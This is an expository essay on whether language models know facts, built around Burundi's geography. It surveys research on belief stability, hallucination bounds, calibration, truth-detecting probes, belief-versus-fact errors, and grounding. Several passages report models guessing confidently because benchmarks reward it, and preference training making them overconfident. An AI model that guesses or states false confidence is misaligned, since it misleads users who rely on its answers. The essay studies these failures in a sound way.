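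The location of Burundi would also be an odd choice for a core belief. The researchers use the term for beliefs that many other beliefs depend on, and they call the claim about Madrid the most peripheral of their five claims. A person can know thousands of facts that they would give up if a trusted friend insisted, so a model could lack core beliefs and still know geography.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures the stability of a model's beliefs by degree. It uses probes to estimate, from the model's hidden states, the probability the model assigns to a statement, P. It then repeats the estimate for "Given x, P", where x is another statement that the model doesn't reject. The stability of P is the share of these other statements for which P's probability stays above a threshold. For example, if it stays above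 the threshold for 176 of 200 statements, P's stability is 0.88.

Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights, beliefs about which country a city is in had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. The models were then challenged in conversation. Among beliefs that had started out equally probable, the less stable ones changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%).

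This is better evidence than a count of lapses because it predicts which beliefs will change. It still depends on the probe's estimates, and some of the changes may come from the odd wording of sentences such as "Given that Lima is in Peru, Oslo is in Norway". Dies and colleagues also tested smaller models than the strongest ones in the other two studies. Their results suggest that simple geographical facts are among the more stable things a model has learned, even if a determined user can sometimes get it to say otherwise.

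### People fail these tests too

People are inconsistent in many of the same ways. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. Someone learning Swahili may understand a written word but be unable to produce it from the English. Calderon and colleagues compare a model's recall failures to having a name on the tip of one's tongue, and Smolin and Wilder note that people also contradict themselves when the framing of a question changes.

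People sometimes fail to use facts they know, and the more often this happens, the weaker a single failed test is as evidence that a model doesn't know a fact. Suppose Alice thinks it 90% likely that BOT knows where Burundi is (odds of 9 to 1), and BOT then fails a reversal question. Suppose also that something that doesn't know the fact would fail 95% of the time. If something that knows the fact would fail only 1% of the time, the odds fall to about 1 to 11. If it would fail 30% of the time, they fall only to about 3 to 1.

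GPT-5's recall was 9 points worse in one direction, and people show similar unevenness. But GPT-3 never produced Daphne Barrington's name from a description of her film, and it gave her name no higher probability than a random one. A person who had read that sentence in 30 different wordings might struggle to recall her name, but would probably recognise it or at least find it more likely than a stranger's. The human comparison therefore supports saying that GPT-5 knows some facts it can't always recall, but it gives no reason to say that GPT-3 knew who directed the film.

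## Whether models track truth or only what is often written

A model that tracked only what people usually write would still get most geography right, because what people write about geography is usually true. To find out whether a model tracks truth, researchers have to look at cases where what people usually write is false.

Shanahan claims that a bare model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the word sequences it predicts. This is a stronger claim than his sentence about Burundi, which only distinguishes expecting a word from knowing a fact. The claim could mean that a network with fixed weights doesn't respond when the world changes, which is also true of a printed atlas. Or it could mean that nothing in the network distinguishes true statements from false ones, even on subjects its training text covered. Researchers can test the second reading.

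### A capital that moved

Burundi's capital is a useful example because the right answer changed. In December 2018, Africanews' *Burundi to move political capital to Gitega* reported that the government had adopted a bill making Gitega the political capital and leaving Bujumbura as the economic capital. Parliament approved the change on 16 January 2019, and The EastAfrican's *Burundi to change its capital city* said the move would take three years. A later decree of the Government of Burundi gives the law's date as 4 February 2019.

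"The capital of Burundi is Bujumbura" was true for decades and became false, or at least incomplete, in early 2019. Most books and web pages from before then still have the old answer, and some newer pages have presumably copied it. Pretraining penalizes a model for giving the old answer a low probability in any of these texts, even though it is out of date.

Suppose the training text has 1,000 sentences from before 2019 that name Burundi's capital as "Bujumbura", and 400 later ones, of which 320 say "Gitega" and 80 still say "Bujumbura". These figures are invented, and each name is treated as a single token. If the network can't infer when a sentence was written, its loss is lowest when it gives "Gitega" a probability of 320/1,400, or about 0.23. Its average loss is then 0.538 nats, and its most probable answer is out of date. If it can infer the date from the surrounding text, it can give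 "Bujumbura" a probability near 1 in the older sentences and "Gitega" 0.8 in the newer ones, which lowers the average loss to 0.143 nats. Training therefore rewards a network for recording when each answer was correct as well as how often people wrote it. But someone who asks the question without a date may still get the old answer.

Dates don't help a model recognize popular falsehoods, because these were never true. *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same kind, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions better. These were early models, and post-training has since reduced such errors.

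In fiction, a sentence can be probable and false without being a mistake. A network that predicts both novels and encyclopedias should give "the Shire" a high probability in a passage about Frodo and a low one in a list of English counties. Representing which kind of text it is predicting would help the network do this. But the raw probability still doesn't measure truth, so evidence that a model is sensitive to truth has to come from something else.

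The vote in Burundi's parliament can still affect a model's answer because journalists reported it, editors changed encyclopedias, developers collected the new text, and training adjusted the weights to fit it. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) calls it "derivative answerability" when people's corrections to their own texts survive into a trained model. He contrasts this with live answerability, which requires a current route for new discrepancies to affect the output. If Burundi moved its capital again tomorrow, a network whose training had ended would have no such route. Shanahan is right about facts that change after training, but his point doesn't show that the network is insensitive to facts that changed earlier.

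### Why a base model invents birthdays

Models also produce plausible falsehoods that nobody has written, called hallucinations. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They argue that pretraining leads to errors like these even if every sentence in the training text is true. Their analysis extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), in which Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived a lower bound on the rate of such errors.

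The new analysis connects writing statements to judging them. Imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are true statements from the training text and the other half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement whenever its probability for that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

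error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ measures miscalibration, and is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. A model can fail the test by accepting errors, in which case it sometimes writes them. It can also fail by rejecting valid statements. If its calibration is good, the probability that those statements should have had must then go mostly to errors.

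Suppose the birthday of a minor official in Gitega never appears in the training text. Of the 365 possible statements, one is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all 365 statements. It is right about every error but wrong about the true birthday, which makes up half of the test, so its error rate in judging is 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a minimum error rate in writing of 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

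To apply this to a whole training set, we can use the facts that appear exactly once to estimate how often a model will face questions about people it has never read about. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species she had seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text are the only ones about that person, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could memorise every birthday it has read, including those it has read only once, and still make these errors about other people.

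The exact bound is a little lower. For N training statements, it is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 100 million statements, 20% of them seen only once, and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million statements, the minimum falls to about 8% because the estimate is less certain.

The share seen once is a share of statements rather than people. If a text gives Einstein's birthday 800 times and 200 other birthdays once each, that share is 20%, although almost everyone in the text appears only once. The bound therefore applies to questions that come up in the same proportions as in the training text. A model could have a very different error rate on a quiz with one question about each person. Rwanda's southern neighbour is more like Einstein's birthday than a birthday given once, and Kalai and colleagues note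 that large models seldom make mistakes about facts that come up often.

The result concerns base models because pretraining makes δ small. If the shares of the training text and the model's output above the threshold differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, and training tends to find such improvements. A base model that never hallucinated would therefore have to be badly calibrated. But the result doesn't mean deployed systems have to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else.

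They also say that their analysis doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a distribution of text, so a diffusion model would make them too. Hallucinations are therefore poor evidence that next-token prediction in particular prevents a model from tracking truth.

The inequality also implies that a well-calibrated model that writes errors only 2% of the time can misjudge at most about 1% of the items in Is-It-Valid, provided the possible errors vastly outnumber the valid statements. Its probabilities would then separate true statements from plausible false ones very well. But the theorem assumes that all the training text is true, so it can't show whether the model is tracking truth or only what people tend to write. If the text mostly named Bujumbura as the capital of Burundi, that outdated answer would count as "valid".

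### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing the official's birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, slightly more than saying "I don't know". Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

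"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, the deduction is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which doesn't fit its own formula). A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should say "I don't know". At 80% confidence, it would expect 0.2 points and should answer.

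This explains why a developer who wanted high scores would train a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues analyse the incentive but don't compare models trained under different grading rules, so their work doesn't show how much of the hallucination in current models comes from these scores. Search wouldn't remove the incentive, since guessing still scores better when the search finds nothing.

DeVilling blames a different incentive, human raters' preference for polished, confident answers. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who has to care what the truth is in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who is indifferent to it. DeVilling argues that preference training makes models indifferent to truth because truth plays no part in the reward. That seems too strong, since raters notice some errors and mark them down, and reinforcement learning on checkable results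 rewards correct answers directly. It would be more accurate to say that truth affects the reward only as far as raters recognise it or the answer key records it.

### Confidence and accuracy

In OpenAI's 2023 tests, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, with an average gap of 0.007 between its confidence and its accuracy. After post-training, the gap was 0.074.

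Preference training can make a model overconfident by sharpening its probabilities. For example, it might raise the probability of "Burundi" from 0.9 to 0.985 even though similar answers are still right only 90% of the time.

Some of this miscalibration is easy to reverse. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that raising the temperature largely corrected the calibration of a preference-trained model. In the example, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, which reduces the probability from 0.985 to about 0.89. The preference-trained model still had most of the information about which answers were uncertain, but its probabilities were too extreme.

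Developers can also reward calibration directly. Mehul Damani and colleagues did this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where a model states a confidence q with each answer and loses (q − 1)² points if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 points on average if it states 60% and 0.40 if it states 100%. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning worsened the models' calibration, while the new reward improved it without reducing accuracy. Whether post-training harms calibration therefore depends on the reward.

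A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell true answers from false ones. If it gave every option in a four-choice exam a probability of 25%, it would be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers. Calibration is more informative when a model is confident about some answers and unsure about others, and the confident ones are more often right. GPT-4's base model had this pattern, so its probabilities carried information about which answers were correct. But in written text, the correct letter usually follows a multiple-choice question, so predicting the text and tracking the truth mostly lead to the same answer.

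### Looking for a truth signal

Another approach is to ignore the model's output and train a probe on its hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), with statements about subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training data. The probes were right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model.

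These probes learned from labels that people supplied. Collin Burns and colleagues avoided labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They looked for a direction in the hidden states that could be used to assign probabilities to a statement and its negation. The two probabilities had to add up to 1, with one close to 1 and the other close to 0. Truth has this property, because "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and "Burundi is not south of Rwanda" can't both be true or both false. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was slightly more accurate than asking the models directly.

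Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised both methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They trained probes of Azaria and Mitchell's kind on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones. A probe that detected truth should have classified the negated statements correctly, but these probes often did no better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes could satisfy Burns's conditions very well without reliably separating true statements from false ones. This can happen because other properties also reverse under negation. If most people believe a statement, they generally don't believe its negation, so a probe for common opinion would satisfy the conditions too.

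Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues showed a similar problem in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). When they added a fictional character's opinion to each prompt, the method of Burns and colleagues often found the character's opinion instead of the right answer.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, answered part of the criticism by comparing truth with probability. Negated sentences help separate the two, because a false one such as "Oslo is not in Norway" can be more probable than a true one such as "Oslo is not in Peru", which people rarely have reason to write. In some of the paper's sets of negated statements, the true ones were on average less probable than the false ones. Probes trained on both statements and their negations could still pick out the true ones, while probes trained to identify likely text did poorly.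 When Marks and Tegmark shifted the model's hidden states along the direction a probe had found, the model treated false statements as true and vice versa.

In *Truth Is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues suggested why the earlier probes had failed on negations. They found one direction that separated true from false statements, both ordinary and negated, and another that separated them in opposite ways for the two kinds. A probe trained only on ordinary statements would mix the two directions and make errors on negated statements.

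Dies and colleagues use a newer probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They found that its probabilities were approximately coherent. Making them obey the rules of a three-valued probability theory typically required an adjustment of between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject.

These results are evidence that something in a network distinguishes truth from likelihood. In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief: it should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Marks and Tegmark's experiments provide evidence of accuracy and use on simple statements, but the evidence of uniformity is weaker. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes trained to detect errors in one kind of task often failed on others, which suggests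 that models have several signals for truth rather than one.

### Answers a model has but doesn't give

A network may output a wrong answer even when its hidden states contain information about the right one. Orgad and colleagues found cases where a model repeatedly gave a wrong answer although a probe could identify the right one among its attempts. The signal was strongest at the tokens of the answer, so studies that examined only the last token of the reply missed much of it.

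Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap in *Inside-Out* (2025). They paired right and wrong answers to a question and counted how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. Methods that used a probe on the model's hidden states scored 40% better on average, in relative terms, than methods that used only its outputs. For example, going from 50% to 70% of pairs ranked correctly would be a 40% improvement. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

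The experiment shows that a model's output is a poor measure of how well its hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It does not establish that the models knew these answers and withheld them, because the probe received the right answer as one of its candidates, and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

Networks also represent whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found some features in Google's Gemma 2 models that responded to the names of players, films, cities and songs the models knew about, and others that responded to unknown names. Activating the unknown-name features made the chat model refuse to answer questions about well-known people, while activating the known-name features made it invent facts about people who didn't exist. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so preference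 training seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a person they had invented, Claude correctly declined to answer. When they activated the features for a known answer, it said he played chess. The mechanism can also fail without intervention. Asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave one that he didn't write, apparently because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

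A familiarity signal would help a model avoid inventing birthdays, because the official from Gitega would seem unfamiliar. It wouldn't help the model identify Burundi's current capital, because Bujumbura and Gitega both appear in many texts about Burundi and would both seem familiar.

### Telling a belief from a fact

Some experiments test models on what other people believe. If a user says "I believe that Bujumbura is the capital of Burundi" and then asks "Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, even though the claim is out of date. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues tested questions of this kind in *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and in a larger study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), which covered 24 models and 13,000 questions.

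The models did much worse when the user's belief was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which reasons before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely on average to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025) reports that these newer models acknowledged 95% of other people's false beliefs but only 62.6% of the user's.

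The good results for Mary show that these models can separate what someone believes from what is true. They usually failed on the user's own beliefs because they corrected the user instead of answering. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested this explanation on ten newer open-weight models. They varied the verb in questions such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. With "am certain", the gap was 49 points. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

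Fact-checking explains the reversal well. A model that checks the claim instead of the user's attitude will tend to deny that the user believes a false claim but confirm that the user doubts it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 42.9% of the passages were mainly fact-checking. When the claim was false, answers after such reasoning were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for answers after other reasoning.

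Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for four verbs that express belief, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore do the task much better than their first answers suggested. Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim while they answered. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy when asked whether those claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no clear improvement. Nguyen and Salim didn't test commercial models such as GPT-5, so it isn't known whether the strongest systems still make this mistake.

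These errors are usually cited as evidence that models confuse beliefs with facts, but they are also evidence against the strong reading of Shanahan's claim. Whether Bujumbura is the capital has no bearing on whether the user believes it is, so a model that couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones should answer the same way whether the belief was true or false. The newer models in the study by Suzgun and colleagues also identified true claims as true 91.1% of the time and false claims as false 91.5%. The models might still be responding to how well a claim fits what reliable sources say, rather than to whether it is true.

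### Truth, or agreement among reliable texts

Researchers can use negated sentences to test whether a model is tracking probability instead of truth, and popular misconceptions to test whether it is tracking common opinion. A model that passes both tests might still be tracking something like agreement among encyclopedias, textbooks and other careful sources. Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). They suggest that a model groups together the kinds of writers who tend to be right and represents what such a writer would say. In their experiments with invented arithmetic, models could apply what they had learned about one truthful writer to another only if the truthful writers had something in common in the training text.

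Dies and colleagues found that models tended to agree on which statements were unusually stable or fragile, even after accounting for how probable each model considered the statements. Of the correlations between pairs of models, 99.0% were positive. But the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe, so the researchers say this doesn't by itself show that the pattern comes from inside the models. The models probably also learned from many of the same texts. If so, their agreement is little evidence that they track truth independently of those texts.

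Facts that nobody has written down are a better test. Suppose all the training texts say that one invented town is north of another, but also give latitudes that imply the opposite. If a truth signal in the network followed the latitudes, the network would be doing more than counting how many reliable texts assert the sentence. But the latitudes also come from the texts, so this experiment can't separate truth from what the texts as a whole support.

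Testing whether a model tracks truth or only what is often written would require a case where the texts as a whole point to the wrong answer. From the 1920s, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the figure until Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan published a count of 46 in 1956. A model trained only on text from before then would presumably classify "Humans have 48 chromosomes" as true. This would show that its signal followed the texts. But a careful scholar who had only read those books would have made the same mistake, and we wouldn't conclude that the scholar was insensitive to truth. Unlike the model, though, the scholar could have learned to prepare cells and count the chromosomes under a microscope.

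## Whether knowledge needs contact with the world

According to step 3 of Shanahan's argument, knowing anything requires a way to check words against something other than words, and a bare model has none. A scholar who doubts a textbook's chromosome count can look down a microscope, and Bob can look at a map or drive to the border. Philosophers discuss this requirement as the problem of grounding, where grounding is a connection between words and the things they are about that doesn't run only through other words. Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese.

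A model could lack contact with the world in two ways. Its word "Burundi" might not refer to the country, in which case none of its sentences could express knowledge of it. Or the word might refer to the country, but the model might have no way to check whether its sentences are true. Shanahan's argument is about the second problem, and he takes no position on the first. Other sceptics think that the words of a system trained only on text have no meaning.

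### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) gives the best-known argument for this view (NLU is natural language understanding). Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

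The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't understand what she is talking about and can't help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs each matching an expression e with a communicative intent i that people can use e to convey. One pair might match "What country is south of Rwanda?" with the intention of finding out which country that is. Understanding is working out i from e. The octopus receives only the expressions, so they argue that it can't learn which intents go with them, however long it listens.

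They make the same point about programming. A model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen what any program does with an input, can't learn how to run one. They concede that some of this code includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. A learner that could recognise and interpret these tests would have partial grounding. They also accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs. Their argument therefore covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Developers now also train many models on captioned images and on code that passes or fails its tests.

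The bear was a poor test. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 A's question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Any current chatbot can give more useful advice, because it has learned from far more than two people's conversations. Bender and Koller expected that more text wouldn't help, since people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network that can identify Texas as the state containing Dallas, and then name Austin as its capital, isn't limited to memorised replies.

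A better test is to have the octopus pick out a coconut from a row of objects. It couldn't do this from the telegraph messages alone, which is a real gap in its understanding of "coconut". It is less clear that there is a similar gap for "Burundi". If someone left Bob on an unmarked hillside in Burundi, he couldn't tell that he wasn't in Rwanda, but we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't understand the name "Burundi".

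### Whether a model's "Burundi" is about Burundi

Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack such intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence, they say, there would be no fact about which kind of bat it meant. They extend the point to all words, since any string of letters could mean something else in some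 possible language. Sita can mean the animal without thinking about these other meanings, as long as her concept of the animal, rather than of the equipment, explains why she said "bat".

That standard is low enough that a model might meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever it means, but this is true only when the word enters the network. Once attention has added context, the hidden state at "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from the one in a sentence about cricket. The Texas features in Claude also explained why it said "Austin". The single vocabulary entry for "bat" doesn't settle whether such states are about Texas or only about the word "Texas", which is still in dispute.

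Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the octopus argument's assumption that meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, or one larger than a house, because they know that people buy a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, which Piantadosi and Hill favour, a concept's meaning comes largely from its relations to other concepts, such as those between stamps, payment and letters. Text contains evidence of these relations because people used the concepts to write it.

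Piantadosi and Hill cite research in which a model trained only on text recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to each other. Given a few examples linking words to real colours, models could then match their own arrangement of colours to the real one. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but deny that this leaves it with no concept at all.

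Their account works better for "postage stamp" than for "Burundi". If a distant planet had countries with the same borders and history as ours, the relations among their names would be the same too, so those relations couldn't make "Burundi" stand for the country in Africa. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language with the same sentences as English, used equally often, but with very different meanings. A model trained on that language would have the same weights as one trained on English. This seems a good argument that weights alone don't determine what a name refers to.

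But what is inside a person's head doesn't determine what her words refer to either. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, another planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like someone on Earth on the inside and still refer to the other liquid when she says "water", because her community has always used the word for that liquid.

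Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to models. In a version of one of their examples, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on a website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved it, so the only thing Lucy believes about Peano is false. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model gets its names in the same way. The words in its training text have a history of meaningful use, which may be enough to connect the model's word "Burundi" to the country.

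Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard "Napoleon" and gave the name to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must require very little, since most people couldn't describe it, and they see no clear argument that a model can't have one. Kripke's condition distinguishes borrowing a name from giving it a new use, and a chatbot can follow that distinction in practice by using "Napoleon" for the emperor until a user introduces an aardvark called Napoleon. Someone who thinks this isn't enough needs to say what more the intention involves.

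Researchers have disagreed about this for years. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Mandelkern and Linzen's account seems the most convincing for place names. If it is right, BOT's answer is about Burundi, but this doesn't mean BOT can tell whether the answer is true.

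### What Bob has that a model lacks

Most people who know where Burundi is have never been there. They learned it from a teacher, a book or a map. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. If it didn't count as knowledge, people would know little geography and almost no history. A person therefore doesn't need direct contact with Burundi to know where it is, and anyone who denies that a language model can know this has to find some other difference between the model and the person.

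Surveyors mapped the country's border, cartographers copied their maps and a teacher showed one to Bob. Similar chains of causes lead to the sentences in a model's training text, so the difference can't just be that such a chain connects Bob to the country. Reynolds points out that a chain like this isn't enough, because propaganda also leaves lasting traces in a model. The chain must also carry people's corrections to the model. It very likely does for Burundi's location, since readers would soon complain about an atlas that put it north of Rwanda.

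Bob can also weigh his sources, though philosophers disagree about whether he has to. David Hume thought people should believe testimony only because experience shows that it tends to be accurate. Thomas Reid thought they may trust it unless they have a reason for doubt. On Reid's view, a small child can learn from her mother where Burundi is without assessing her mother's reliability. Pretraining rewards a network for distinguishing careful writers from careless ones, because they continue their sentences differently. But it rewards the network equally for predicting either kind of writer, so it doesn't train the network to favor the careful ones, though later training on checked answers can.

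Other people can correct Bob. The cross-entropy loss corrects a network at every token, but only towards what somebody wrote. Reinforcement learning on checked answers corrects it towards an answer key. Reynolds says a training process of this kind can detect and repair errors, but only on the subjects the checker covers and while training continues. After training, a user's correction lasts only for that conversation unless the surrounding software saves it.

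Knowledge doesn't seem to require the ability to retain corrections, though. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts, but he kept much of what he had learned earlier. If someone had told him that a border had moved, he would soon have forgotten it, but it would be odd to conclude from this that he didn't know where Canada was.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks that a model lacks a place in the human practice of holding one another to account. If Bob sends Alice to the wrong country, she can demand an explanation and trust him less in future. When a model makes the same mistake, only people can judge the answer incorrect and bear responsibility for it. Fenoglio says that greater ability wouldn't change this, because accountability is a position in a practice, not a skill that a test could detect. This is a good reason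 to be careful about saying that a model asserts or promises things. It is less relevant to knowledge, since a castaway who answers to nobody can still know where he was born.

The remaining difference, which Shanahan relies on, is that Bob can check. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory-deprivation chamber since birth and reaches the world only through a screen of text. Izzy can't go to Burundi or look at a map. But if he can send messages, he can ask several people where it is, notice when they disagree and ask them why. It is hard to deny that he could learn some geography this way. If so, step 3 is too strong in requiring contact with something other than words. It is more plausible if it requires only that a knower can look for further evidence, which a bare model can't do either.

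None of this prevents Alice from learning from BOT. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think BOT's words are meaningless, like a sentence that an ant accidentally traces in the sand, but they say Alice can still gain knowledge by treating the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. The comparison leaves out that Alice has more reason to trust BOT than the ant, because BOT's answers depend on what people wrote about Burundi.

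Alice could even learn from a source that doesn't know the answer. In *Learning from Words* (2008), the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils come to know things she doesn't believe. So if Alice learns from BOT where Burundi is, that doesn't show BOT knew.

### From a bare model to a robot in Kigali

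Shanahan ranks systems by how cautious he thinks people should be about saying that a system believes something. The systems that call for less caution have more ways to check their answers.

The bare model is at the bottom. If its weights favour "Tanzania" as Rwanda's southern neighbour, it can't discover the mistake.

The person talking to a simple chatbot can correct it. If BOT says "Tanzania", Alice can object, and her objection becomes part of the text from which BOT computes its next reply. Shanahan mentions agreement with other speakers as one outside standard of truth. But BOT can judge Alice's objection only by comparing it with the conversation and its own weights, and in the experiments on pressure, chatbots sometimes accepted wrong corrections.

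A model that accepts images can look at a map that Alice uploads, but this is a check only if the map affects the answer. The model could ignore the map and say "Burundi" because that is the usual answer. Alice could test this by swapping the labels of Burundi and Uganda and asking which country the map shows to the south. Shanahan raises a similar worry about a model that says a picture contains a dog. The model may be responding to a kennel, because dogs and kennels often appear together in its training images. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that made guesses about an image, checked them and then trained itself to stop making the false ones.

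A system that can search and run code doesn't depend on what Alice supplies. It can find an encyclopedia article, look up coordinates and run a short program to compare latitudes. Kigali is at about 1.9° south and Gitega at about 3.4° south, so the program would confirm that Burundi's capital is further south than Rwanda's. The program would check only the comparison, and the system would still have to take the coordinates from a source. The system as a whole has gained a way to check, but Shanahan stresses that the language model inside it is still a sequence predictor with no more access to the world than before.

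A robot can use sensors to check its surroundings. Shanahan's example is SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model scores how useful each possible action would be, such as finding a sponge to clean up a spill. A separate module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether each action is feasible, and the robot chooses an action using both scores. The language model might strongly recommend picking up a sponge, but the robot won't try if no sponge is there. Shanahan still advises caution about such robots, because they have a small range of actions and their language models learned from text rather than by talking with people while doing things with them.

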